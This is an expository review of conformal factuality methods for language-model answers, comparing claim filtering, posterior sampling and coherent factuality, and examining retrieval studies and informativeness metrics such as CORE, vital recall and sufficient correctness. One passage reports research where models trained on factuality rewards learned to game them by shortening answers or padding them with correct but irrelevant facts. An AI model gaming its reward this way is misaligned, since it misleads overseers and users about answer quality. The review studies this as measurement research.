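Suppose the model solves a problem in six attempts out of 20, and the scoring rule accepts exactly those six. A filter that works on a single attempt starts from a wrong solution 70% of the time. Posterior sampling returns a complete, correct solution 73% of the time and abstains otherwise. If the model never solves the problem, the scoring rule accepts nothing and the system always abstains. With weaker scores, some wrong solutions also pass, and calibration has to raise τ until enough of them are rejected.

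The first row of the table shows a drawback of this design. Even when every attempt passes, the system returns no answer one time in ten. This happens regardless of the quality of the answers, much like with a filter that decides by coin toss.

### Posterior sampling compared with filtering

Emmenegger and colleagues compared the two approaches on biographies of 682 people and other subjects and on 500 MATH problems. They generated the answers with Llama 3.3 70B, scored the claims with GPT-4o, and checked them with GPT-5.4, using a Wikipedia article for each biography. They averaged the results over ten random splits, each with 50 questions for testing and the rest for calibration. Their version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted whole sentences and did not use a second model to tidy the result.

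Both methods met their targets, but their answers differed in usefulness. Emmenegger and colleagues published the usefulness results as curves without exact values. On MATH, they counted a solution as complete if it reached the correct final answer, and counted abstentions as incomplete. At low targets, posterior sampling was at a disadvantage because of its built-in abstentions. At targets of about 60% and above, the filter left very many solutions incomplete, while posterior sampling left far fewer. Among the solutions that posterior sampling showed, the share that were complete rose with the target.

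The clearest evidence for changing the generation comes from comparing stricter filtering with stricter sampling. A stricter filter deletes more steps from an answer and is more likely to remove its conclusion. Stricter sampling instead discards more whole attempts, so those that remain still have their conclusions and are more likely to be right.

Results on the biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4 rated each one from 1 to 5 for completeness, fluency and helpfulness. Among the biographies that users would see, ratings fell less steeply with posterior sampling as the target rose, mainly because the texts stayed more complete and helpful. When Emmenegger and colleagues included abstentions, which read "I don't know who or what" the subject is, posterior sampling scored below the filter because GPT-5.4 rated heavily cut biographies higher than abstentions.

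The filter removes some claims from nearly every answer, whereas posterior sampling leaves answers to easy questions almost intact but returns empty answers to hard ones. Posterior sampling's non-empty biographies were longer than the filter's, but slightly more likely to contain an error.

### The price in samples, labels and graphs

Posterior sampling requires generating 20 answers to each new question and rating every claim in them with the scoring model. Calibration on 632 biography subjects meant checking 12,640 biographies for errors, whereas ordinary filtering needs only one per subject. GPT-5.4 can check that many, but doing it by hand would be impractical.

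The exact guarantee applies to a choice among a fixed number of sampled answers, and extends to the model's full range of answers only as the number of samples approaches infinity. Emmenegger and colleagues tested a common shortcut, which is to draw answers one at a time until one passes and give up after 50 tries. With β at 0.1 or 0.2, the error rate stayed within its limit even when they counted every failed search as a false answer. The error rate exceeded its limit when β was near zero and the target was high, unless the system abstained after a failed search.

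Coherent factuality is cheaper to run. Rubin-Toles and colleagues needed eight model queries per problem, which cost less than $0.10 with GPT models. Labelling can take a lot of work, because a person who judges coherence directly may have to consider many combinations of claims. Their shortcut needs only one label per claim. Annotators judge whether each claim would be true if its ancestors in the graph were true, and the labels for combinations of claims follow from the graph. On MATH, thresholds set this way still worked when checked against direct human judgements.

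The shortcut relies on an accurate graph. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true logical dependencies may be unavailable in practice. The guarantee still holds with a bad graph if people judge the filtered solutions directly, but with the labels that take less work, a missing arrow can make an unsupported step look sound. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that all ten of the GPT-4o graphs they checked met their requirements, compared with only four of ten drawn by Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o struggled with longer solutions. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained circular dependencies, since facts about a person's life seldom follow from one another.

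Posterior sampling needs no graph, and its results depended little on the scoring model. Emmenegger and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's stated confidence with a score based on its word probabilities, and in another test used smaller models for both writing and scoring. The method met its targets in both tests, and the usefulness of its answers changed little.

### Whether a high-scoring answer can be bland

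Requiring an answer to be coherent does not prevent it from containing too little information. The opening of any coherently factual solution is also coherently factual, so the line "the expression under the square root must be nonnegative" would count as a success on its own.

Posterior sampling favors answers with fewer claims. An answer's score is the product of its claims' scores, none of which exceeds 1, so adding a claim can never help the answer pass. If every claim scores 0.95, a biography with three claims scores 0.86 and one with ten scores 0.60, so only the shorter one passes a threshold of 0.8. A long biography could still pass if each of its claims scored close to 1, which is easiest to achieve with general statements.

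The scoring instructions required GPT-4o to give a score of 1.0 to anything that was not a factual claim, including "I don't know" and other expressions of uncertainty. If Llama itself wrote such a reply, it would pass every threshold, so the output could contain these replies as well as the abstentions that the method adds on purpose.

On MATH, bland solutions can be detected because they do not reach the correct final answer. The solutions shown became more complete, which suggests that selection did not favour bland ones. Biographies have no final answer to check. Posterior sampling selected biographies with more claims than the filtered ones, but the number of claims does not measure how specific they were.

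## How many answers survive filtering, and are the survivors more reliable?

A filter that leaves few answers may still be useful if it selects ones that are much more reliable than the model's raw output. If the surviving answers are no more reliable than the raw output, the filter meets its guarantee only by returning empty answers, as the coin-tossing filter did. Empty answers can therefore be defended as honest only if the surviving answers are more reliable.

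Rehman and Yeh measured how many answers survive filtering and how reliable they are in two studies of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from passages found by searching a document collection. In some of their results, filtering does well at keeping the more reliable answers, but in others it is hard to distinguish from withholding answers at random.

### Two ways of searching, one filter

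The earlier study, from September 2026, covers multi-hop retrieval, where one search depends on the result of another. To find where a film's director was born, for example, a system must first find out who directed the film. Rehman and Yeh allowed up to three searches per question, each returning up to ten passages. Between searches, a language model read up to five of them and wrote the next query. The search stopped early if it found nothing new.

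In the October 2026 study, the model acted as an agent. After an initial search, it decided whether to search again or finish, with a limit of three searches. Rehman and Yeh point out that a decision to finish does not guarantee that the evidence is sufficient.

Both studies used 60 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents. Rehman and Yeh randomly split each dataset's 60 answers into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 such splits.

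In the multi-hop study, between 55.60% and 76.03% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. At a 95% target, the overall rate rose to between 95.80% and 97.20%, so every configuration met the target. The answers that still contained something varied much more:

| Multi-hop retrieval, 95% target | Non-empty rate | Claim retention | Conditional full support |
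|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.70% | 4.41% | 71.72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.80% | 5.16% | 78.48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 22.00% | 8.35% | 90.83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 31.90% | 14.94% | 92.63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.43% | 31.09% | 95.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 51.40% | 28.17% | 93.78% |

On TriviaQA, both models answered about half the questions, and about 94% or 95% of those answers were fully supported. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 96.43% overall but answered fewer than one question in ten. More than a quarter of those answers contained an unsupported claim.

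The extra searches do not seem to have caused the empty answers. When Llama answered the HotpotQA questions after a single search, the filter left 20.97% of answers non-empty at the 95% target, close to the 22.00% in the multi-hop version. Rehman and Yeh treat the single-search run only as a check on their procedure and draw no general comparison from it.

### What happens as the target rises

A useful claim score should make the surviving answers more reliable as the threshold rises. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model that Rehman and Yeh tested in the agent study, showed this pattern on Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini did not:

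| Target level | GPT-4o-mini, multi-hop: non-empty | GPT-4o-mini: conditional full support | GPT-6 Luna, agent: non-empty | GPT-6 Luna: conditional full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.60% | 70.28% | 79.27% | 78.06% |
| 85% | 46.43% | 74.34% | 63.03% | 82.23% |
| 90% | 31.97% | 73.89% | 51.37% | 84.53% |
| 92.5% | 20.60% | 73.48% | 35.77% | 86.15% |
| 95% | 9.70% | 71.72% | 17.23% | 89.14% |

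Without filtering, 65.33% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported. With filtering at the 95% target, 89.14% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, but the model answered only about one question in six.

For GPT-4o-mini, conditional full support fell slightly with each step above the 85% target. The share of retained claims that were supported also fell, from 88.60% at the 85% target to 82.10% at 95%, because the stricter thresholds removed a larger share of the supported claims than of the unsupported ones. The overall full-support rate kept rising only because more answers were empty.

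The table shows that the overall rate can rise with either pattern. But these two configurations differ in the model, the search method and the model that checked the claims, so the table is not evidence that agents search better or that newer models filter better.

### Why the published conditional rates look too high

Rehman and Yeh calculated the conditional rates in both tables by finding the rate within each split that had at least one non-empty answer, then averaging those rates. This gives a split with one surviving answer as much weight as a split with nine. Suppose the only surviving answer in one split is fully supported, and so are five of the nine in another. The average of the two rates is 78%, but only six of the ten surviving answers, or 60%, are fully supported.

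A user who sees all the surviving answers experiences the pooled rate, which counts each of them once. Rehman and Yeh do not report pooled rates, but their overall figures imply them. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, 3.57% of all answers failed at the 95% target and 9.70% were non-empty. Every failure is a non-empty answer, so

Pr(S|N) = 1 − 0.0357/0.0970 ≈ 63%.

This is about nine points below the published 71.72%. The same calculation gives 74% on HotpotQA, compared with the published 78.48%. At the 90% target, GPT-4o-mini's pooled rate on Natural Questions is about 69%, so the pooled figures fall more steeply between the 90% and 95% targets than the averaged ones do.

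The gap arises because the splits with strict thresholds are also the ones where surviving answers are fully supported. At the 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 recorded scores. One of the 60 answers contains the highest-scoring unsupported claim. In about half the splits, that answer is in the calibration set and sets the threshold, so no unsupported claim in the test set can pass and any surviving answer is fully supported. In the other splits, it is in the test set, where it always keeps its unsupported claim, and the lower threshold lets more of the other answers through.

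That one answer should therefore account for slightly more than half of the failures at the 95% target, and the three answers with the highest-scoring unsupported claims should together account for about nine in ten. If the checking model had mislabelled one of those three claims, the whole row for that configuration could be different.

### How much of the emptiness comes from 30 calibration answers

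The same small calibration set makes the filter stricter than its stated targets. For the five targets, Rehman and Yeh used the 25th, 27th, 28th, 29th and 30th recorded scores as thresholds. The average rate of full support at each threshold is its rank divided by 31, which gives 80.6%, 87.1%, 90.3%, 93.5% and 96.8%.

The filter labeled 95% therefore had a target of 30/31, or 96.8%, which lowered the allowed error rate from 5% to 3.2%, a reduction of more than a third. In the agent study, moving from the 29th score to the 30th cut the non-empty rate on HotpotQA from 67.30% to 36.47% for GPT-6 Luna and from 72.17% to 38.73% for Llama.

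A very large calibration set would put the 95% threshold between those two ranks, slightly less than halfway up. Linear interpolation suggests that GPT-6 Luna would then have answered about 27% of the Natural Questions instead of 17%, and GPT-4o-mini about 16% instead of 10%. These rough estimates indicate that the small sample explains some of the empty answers but not most of them. A larger set would also do little for GPT-4o-mini's reliability, since its conditional full support was only 73.48% at the next lower target.

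Using 39 of the 60 answers for calibration and the other 21 for testing would have avoided the extra strictness. With 39 calibration answers, the 95% threshold is the 38th score, and 38/40 is exactly 95%.

With only 30 calibration answers, an operator also has little protection against an unlucky draw. A threshold set at the highest of the 30 scores falls short of 95% reliability if all 30 lie in the lower 95% of the full distribution, which has a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. About one in five hospitals that calibrated this way would therefore have a filter that missed its 95% target from then on, although average reliability across all hospitals would be 96.8%.

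The rank also allows an estimate of the pooled rates in the agent study. At the 95% target, the rank implies that 3.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions failed. If so, with 17.23% of answers non-empty, the pooled conditional rate was about 81%, compared with the published average of 89.14%. At the 90% target, the expected failure rate is 9.7% and the non-empty rate was 51.37%, which also gives about 81%. Moving from 90% to 95% may therefore have removed two thirds of the remaining answers without making the rest noticeably more reliable. The failure rate over 100 random splits may not match its expected value, so the two conditional rates could differ by a few points in either direction. Still, this result favours lowering the promised level before removing more content.

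### The filters compared with random silence

If answers are withheld at random, the ones that remain are only as reliable as the unfiltered answers. If a filter's remaining answers are more reliable than that, the filter also leaves more answers non-empty than random withholding would at the same overall failure rate.

The agent study gives the share of unfiltered answers that are fully supported for each configuration. Suppose random silence were also calibrated on 30 answers and so also failed once in 31 times. With 65.33% of unfiltered answers fully supported, it could show (1/31)/(1 − 0.6533), or about 9.3%, of all answers. The last column below comes from this calculation, and the other figures are Rehman and Yeh's. Because random silence never shortens an answer, the last column gives both its non-empty rate and its claim retention.

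| Agent-controlled retrieval, 95% target | Fully supported before filtering | Non-empty after filtering | Conditional full support | Claim retention | Kept by random silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.40% | 36.47% | 95.23% | 23.57% | 17.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65.33% | 17.23% | 89.14% | 10.72% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.33% | 51.20% | 95.56% | 43.16% | 22.0% |
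| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.87% | 38.73% | 93.26% | 27.06% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.83% | 21.00% | 91.47% | 11.77% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.80% | 60.17% | 94.56% | 39.13% | 9.7% |

In all six configurations, the filter did better than withholding answers at random, and this is the kind of selection that defenders of withholding have in mind. For Llama on TriviaQA, it answered six times as many questions as random withholding did and kept four times as much text.

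On Natural Questions, the filter kept barely more text than withholding whole answers at random would have. It spread that text over about twice as many answers, which were shorter but more reliable than the unfiltered ones, even by the lower pooled estimate. The claim scores were therefore useful, but they recovered very little of the content lost to meet the guarantee.

The filter also emptied many fully supported answers. Before filtering, 65.33% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions were fully supported, but only 17.23% of answers were non-empty afterwards. Even if all the remaining answers had been fully supported to begin with, the filter emptied fully supported answers to at least 48% of the questions. Rehman and Yeh had chosen only questions for which Wikipedia contained usable evidence, so a lack of sources can't explain the empty answers, though the agent may have failed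 to find the evidence in some cases.

GPT-4o-mini's multi-hop results are worse. On Natural Questions, the filter left 9.70% of answers non-empty, with a 3.57% failure rate. Withholding answers at random to reach the same failure rate would have left 8.0% of answers if the unfiltered success rate was at the bottom of the study's range (55.60%), and 14.9% if it was at the top (76.03%). The filter kept only 4.41% of claims, less than random withholding would have kept anywhere in that range.

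The pooled reliability of those surviving answers, about 63%, also lies within the range of the unfiltered rates. At best, filtering improved it by about eight points. The survivors had also lost more than half their claims on average, and a shorter answer has fewer places for an error even if its claims are chosen at random. Here the filter met its 95% target almost entirely by returning empty answers. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini's filter likewise kept only 5.16% of the text, while blanking whole answers at random would have kept at least 6.3%.

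The advantage over random silence can shrink as the target rises. In the single-search run with Llama, 61.67% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported. At the 90% target, the filter kept 41.25% of claims, while random silence with the same failure rate would have kept 27%. At 95%, the figures were 11.10% and 10%. The filter removed many false claims, but a few had scores near the top of the scale, and removing them meant deleting almost all the other claims.

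### Claims that resemble the evidence without following from it

The way Rehman and Yeh scored claims helps to explain how a false claim can reach the top of the scale. They used a score from Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*. It converts the question x, the claim c and each retrieved passage d into embeddings and compares their directions. The score is

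R(c) = max(0, max over d of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)),

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. A claim scores highly if some passage resembles both the question and the claim.

A claim's resemblance to a passage is weak evidence that the claim is true. If the passage says a bridge opened in 1932, the claim that it opened in 1923 will probably score nearly as well as the correct claim, because it shares almost every word with the passage. A true claim worded quite differently may score lower than both.

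In the agent study, the score used a passage's similarity to the query that first retrieved it, which might differ from the user's question. This helps when the agent correctly identifies a film's director and then searches for the director's birthplace, because the passage about the birthplace may barely resemble the original question. But if the agent picks the wrong director, passages about that person will match the mistaken query just as well, and false claims based on them could score highly. Rehman and Yeh did not test how often this happened.

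Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well similarity scores flag whole answers that the source documents do not support, with a threshold calibrated to catch 95% of them. When Sinha created the unsupported answers by swapping in answers from other questions, the scores caught about 95% and flagged no correct answers. On HaluEval, a set of plausible errors written by ChatGPT, catching 95% meant flagging every correct answer too. Wrong and correct answers had similar average scores on HaluEval (0.332 and 0.302) but not in the swapped-answer test (0.493 and 0.110).

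A larger embedding model from OpenAI did no better. GPT-4o-mini, when asked to judge the same kind of answers, wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct ones, but it also missed a third of the wrong ones. The embedding threshold was set to catch 95% of wrong answers, so the two false-alarm rates are not directly comparable. Sinha therefore estimated the rate for embeddings at a threshold that caught only 67% of wrong answers, and found that they would still flag about 78% of the correct ones. Sinha notes that flagging everything technically satisfies the guarantee but makes it meaningless in practice.

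This supports the argument for better claim scores. Rehman and Yeh used one embedding model and one scoring formula throughout, so their results show how many answers were lost to a 95% guarantee with a single score that takes little compute. A verifier that checks claims against the passages might keep many more answers at the same target. The good results on TriviaQA show that similarity is sometimes enough. Errors there may have resembled the evidence less closely, but neither study examined the reason.

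### When the model checks its own claims

In both studies, the same model wrote the answers, directed the searches, split the answers into claims and decided which claims were supported. When checking claims, the model had the reference answer and the retrieved passages, which was more information than it had when writing the answer. It could still misread a passage the same way in both steps, and the false claim would then be counted as supported.

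A lenient checker makes a filter look better in two ways. During calibration, it marks fewer claims as unsupported, which lowers the threshold and leaves fewer answers empty. During testing, it misses errors in the remaining answers. A strict checker has the opposite effect. The difference between Llama's 92.63% and GPT-4o-mini's 71.72% on Natural Questions may therefore come partly from how the two models judged claims.

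The agent study gives some reason to suspect this. GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered the same 60 Natural Questions. Before filtering, they had almost the same share of fully supported answers, 65.33% and 64.83%, but Llama had a higher share of supported claims, 86.44% compared with 76.36%. It would be surprising if the small model were really more accurate, so GPT-6 Luna may have been a stricter checker or may have divided its answers into claims differently.

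Comparisons between targets within one configuration are safer, because the answers, scores and labels stay the same and only the threshold changes. The decline in GPT-4o-mini's conditional rate therefore does not depend on how GPT-4o-mini compares with Llama as a checker. However, the decline is based on only a few answers. At the 95% target, an average of about three of the 30 test answers in each split were non-empty, and the 100 splits reused the same 60 answers.

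Repeating the splits shows how sensitive the results are to the choice of calibration answers, but it adds no new questions or new attempts at the old ones. With 60 questions, even an unfiltered rate of 65% has a standard error of about six percentage points. That is small compared with the gap between the 17% of Natural Questions and the 51% of TriviaQA questions that GPT-6 Luna still answered, but nearly as large as the eight-point gap between GPT-4o-mini's surviving answers and the lowest unfiltered rate in its study.

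## What makes an answer informative, and can it be measured?

If someone asks when a bridge opened, "It is a bridge" counts as much as "It opened in 1932" in the non-empty rate, claim retention and conditional full support.

### How padding raises the counts

Suppose a filter leaves most answers empty, and the operator tells the model to open every answer with an obvious truth, such as "Marie Curie was a person". Adding true claims does not move the threshold, so if the obvious truths score above it, every answer keeps at least one claim and the non-empty rate rises to 100%. Conditional full support then equals the overall rate, which the guarantee keeps at or above the target. The lowest non-empty rate that Rehman and Yeh found, 9.70%, could in principle rise to 100% this way without readers learning anything more.

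Padding also raises claim retention. A filter that keeps one claim out of four has a retention of 25%. If the model adds six obvious claims and the filter keeps them all, retention rises to 70%. Splitting claims more finely has a similar effect. If the filter keeps one claim out of two, retention is 50%. If the splitting model breaks the surviving claim into four smaller ones and the filter keeps all four, retention rises to 80%.

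The way software splits a text into claims affects published scores. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) ran several splitting methods on the same biographies and got different numbers of claims and different factuality scores. *TriQua* (2026) proposes a fixed rule that counts each basic statement as one unit and each qualifier attached to it, such as a date, as another. This makes counts easier to compare, but an obvious statement still counts as much as a useful one. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) measures informativeness as the total number of facts in the output, correct or not, so inventing facts also raises the score.

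Models can learn to exploit such counts during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding a model only for the share of its claims that were correct made its answers shorter and less detailed. Rewarding detail as well can lead a model to pad its answers with correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

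### Filters for trivial, repeated and irrelevant claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much obvious and repeated statements can inflate FActScore, a common factuality measure that splits a text into claims and calculates the share that a reference supports. They wrote a few biographies that stated only obvious facts and a few that repeated easy facts in different words. They then trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to write in each style.

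| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.35% |

GPT-2 scored far higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

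CORE is a filter that selects which claims to score. It gives each claim c a weight based on how surprising it is,

w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is a list of statements that are almost certainly true of anyone, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". A claim that follows from the list has a weight near zero, and CORE leaves it out. From the rest, CORE picks the set with the largest total weight in which no claim entails another. "She was a physicist" and "She was a Polish physicist" therefore can't both count. The weight is a form of specificity, since it grows with the amount of information a claim adds.

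In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies and then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies had a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher when CORE was used. An operator could use CORE to select informative, distinct claims and compute claim retention over only those.

CORE uses another model to detect when one claim entails another, and that model makes mistakes. *DnDScore* (2024) applied CORE to claims about Dr. Dre and found that several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper" remained.

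A claim can also be surprising and new but irrelevant to the question. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) call true but irrelevant claims "filler". They trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for improving factuality. Between 36% and 46% of the biographies the trained models wrote contained filler, except with one method that produced almost no text. When a language model removed irrelevant claims before scoring, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual questions.

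The exception, a method called FAITH, often reduced answers to a single word, and most of its answers to the general questions contained no checkable claims. On average, 10% of the claims in an answer were supported when answers without claims counted as 0%, and 78% when Amatya and colleagues left those answers out. These figures imply that about 87% of the answers contained no claims. Claim filtering counts such answers as successes, and scoring them as 100% would raise the average to about 97%.

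### When the deleted claim is the one that matters

The most important claim to a reader is usually the one that answers the question. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested whether existing measures detect when that claim is missing. They collected GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 questions and had a model make two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important information and one with that information wrong. For example, when the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, one altered answer described his resistance to two armies but did not mention the Apache.

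They compared FActScore with two new measures. A language model first labelled some claims as vital to the question. Vital precision is the share of vital claims in the answer that sources support. Vital recall starts from the source documents and gives the share of vital facts there that the answer contains. For questions with a single answer, the averages were:

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
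|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.58% | 82.75% | 76.63% |
| Vital precision | 72.81% | 72.22% | 48.73% |
| Vital recall | 52.44% | 27.45% | 36.70% |

Removing the answer to the question left FActScore almost unchanged. Vital precision did not reflect the omission either, because it is calculated only from the claims that remain. Vital recall fell by almost half. Claim filtering causes this kind of omission, so measuring the damage requires comparing the output with something external, such as a list of required facts or the question.

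Such a list is harder to make for open-ended requests. In a biography, for example, it is unclear whether the person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. On open-ended questions, vital recall fell only from 40.90% to 29.91% when the key fact was missing.

### Sufficient correctness

Chen and colleagues measured the damage from claim filtering by checking whether the remaining text still contains enough correct information to work out the answer, which they call sufficient correctness. A language model receives the question, the reference and the filtered text, and scores the text 1 or 0.

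They gave the answering model a reference for every question, to separate the effect of filtering from failures in finding evidence. Their data came from three sources:

- The FActScore dataset has 601 people, each with a Wikipedia page as the reference. The model had to write a one-paragraph biography. A subset of 198 people covers lesser-known names.
- MATH has 12,446 competition problems. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote out the theorems and formulas needed for each problem without solving it. Most tests used 1,050 problems.
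- Natural Questions supplied 1,000 search queries for most tests. Each had a passage as the reference and a short correct answer.

GPT-5 nano split the answers into claims, labelled each claim as supported or not, and merged the claims left after filtering. In most comparisons of scoring rules, it also wrote the answers, and open models with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters scored the claims.

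With references, unfiltered answers were sufficient more often in every model family. On the lesser-known people, Qwen3 4B with a reference did about as well as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Scoring models given the reference also kept more supported claims and left fewer answers empty, especially at high targets.

Even so, all the scoring rules kept few supported claims at high targets. Chen and colleagues published these results as charts, mostly without exact values, for five targets between 75% and 95%. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. At a 95% target, Qwen3 0.6B preserved sufficient answers about as well as the 32B version on all three datasets, and gpt-oss-120b was not consistently better than gpt-oss-20b. Llama was the exception, as its larger versions did better on biographies. Asking for a numerical score worked better than asking for true or false, and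 averaging several scores also helped. Asking the model to reason first or to highlight evidence gave inconsistent results.

These results weaken the hope that scoring would improve if the scoring model could read a sufficient reference. Such a model should be able to check most claims, yet many supported claims still scored below some unsupported ones. Most of the scoring models tested were small, however, so a stronger verifier might do better.

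### What filtering destroys

A filtered answer may be insufficient because the filter deleted something essential or because the model never wrote it. Conditional sufficient correctness separates the two by considering only questions whose unfiltered answer was sufficient. If y is the unfiltered answer and y′ the filtered one, Chen and colleagues calculate

conditional sufficient correctness = (number of sufficient y′) / (number of sufficient y).

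Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are sufficient before filtering, and 80 of those are still sufficient afterward. Sufficient correctness is then 8% (80 of 1,000). Conditional sufficient correctness is 10% (80 of 800), which means that filtering made 90% of the sufficient answers insufficient.

The conditional measure can never be lower than the unconditional one, because both have the same numerator and the conditional measure divides it by a number no larger than the total. Chen and colleagues report that it matched or exceeded the unconditional one for every model family at a 95% target, and for the Llama models they interpret this as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. But the conditional measure is also higher in the example above, where the filter destroyed 90% of the sufficient answers.

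The ratio of the two measures gives the share of unfiltered answers that were sufficient, 80% in the example. The wider gaps on MATH and Natural Questions therefore suggest that more of the original answers there were insufficient. The filter can be judged by how far the conditional measure falls below 100%.

### Four measures applied to one answer

Suppose someone asks a language model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The model replies with five claims: it is a bridge, it carries trains, its arch spans 503 metres, it opened in 1932, and Gustave Eiffel designed it. Only the last is false. The table compares this reply with five versions that a filter or rewriter might produce.

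| What the reader sees | Non-empty? | Claim retention | Specificity | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five original claims | yes | 100% | high | yes |
| Nothing | no | 0% | none | no |
| "It is a bridge." | yes | 20% | low | no |
| "It is a bridge with a 503-metre arch and carries trains." | yes | 60% | high | no |
| "It is a structure with a long arch, carries vehicles, opened in modern times and had a designer." | yes | 100% | low | no |
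| "It opened in 1932." | yes | 20% | high | yes |

The non-empty rate detects only the blank reply. Claim retention is perfect for the vague rewrite, and it counts "It opened in 1932" no more than "It is a bridge". Specificity is low for the trivial and vague versions, but it also rises when an answer includes the length of the arch, which the reader did not ask about.

Sufficiency is the only measure by which the last version counts as useful and the four above it do not. The original reply also counts as useful, despite its false claim about Eiffel, because it contains enough correct information to answer the question. Sufficiency therefore has to be used alongside the measure of full support.

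The original reply was sufficient, so each insufficient version would also lower conditional sufficient correctness. If the model had written 1923 and the filter had deleted it, the result would still be insufficient, but the conditional measure would exclude this question because the filter would not have removed a sufficient answer.

The rating also depends on the request. If the reader had asked for a short description of the bridge, the version that mentions the arch and the trains would be more helpful than the date alone. An answer doesn't score higher on sufficiency for including more than the minimum, so measuring specificity or counting distinct, relevant claims is still useful for open requests.

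### Small models that check claims

Scoring every claim with a language model is slow. Chen and colleagues compared this method with entailment models, which are much smaller and trained only to judge whether one text follows from another. One version checked each claim against the whole reference. Two others checked each claim against every sentence of the reference, then either averaged the results or rejected any claim that a sentence contradicted.

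On biographies, the version that used the whole reference matched or beat the language models' own confidence scores. Chen and colleagues state that it needed over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, but their own estimates give a smaller saving for a single score:

| Scoring model | Estimated operations | Compared with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (entailment) | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| RoBERTa (entailment) | 1.6 × 10¹² | 3 times |
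| gpt-oss-20b | 1.44 × 10¹³ | 29 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.28 × 10¹³ | 67 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 306 times |

Averaging five scores per claim, as several of the experiments did, could push the ratio for gpt-oss-20b above 100.

Entailment did less well on mathematics, where the language models' confidence scores kept more supported claims and left fewer answers empty. With some models, though, the entailment score on the whole reference preserved more sufficient answers. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* reached a different overall conclusion, that confidence scores from a model with access to the reference generally kept more true claims. In that study, entailment let through the fewest false claims when the researchers added errors on purpose. Operators would need to test both methods on their own questions, but the small entailment models are a reasonable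 first choice for biographies and similar text.

### Planted errors and unfamiliar questions

The guarantee requires calibration answers to resemble new ones. Chen and colleagues tested a mismatch by calibrating on 50 answers written by GPT-4 and filtering answers written by smaller models. The share of fully supported answers often fell below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop on MATH was large.

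With only 50 calibration answers, chance can move a filter's true reliability by about five percentage points at an 80% target and about three at 95%. Chance could therefore explain a small miss, but probably not a large drop. Some entailment scores still met the target with Qwen3 4B, though they kept very few supported claims. With Llama 3.2 3B, entailment scores missed the target as well.

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the supported claims in each test answer with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote each false claim to sound plausible given the question and the reference. It then judged whether a language model might have invented the claim, and wrote another if it was not convincing enough. Chen and colleagues made no such replacements in the calibration answers.

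The share of fully supported answers fell sharply as the number of planted claims rose. On MATH, where changing one digit can make a step wrong, replacing 10% was enough to cause a rapid drop. Setting a very high target recovered some reliability but removed most of the supported claims.

Chen and colleagues then planted false claims in the calibration answers too. With 25% planted in the test answers, calibrating with 10% still left reliability below the target. Calibrating with 25% brought reliability back to the target, and calibrating with 50% made the filter stricter than necessary. But restoring the guarantee left many more answers empty, most of all on MATH.

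Suppose each answer has eight claims, two of which are planted errors, and each planted error has a 10% chance of scoring near the top of the scale. About 19% of answers then contain a false claim with a very high score. A 95% target allows only 5%, so the filter has to set its threshold so high that almost nothing passes. The threshold reflects how common the errors are, but the filter is no better at detecting them.

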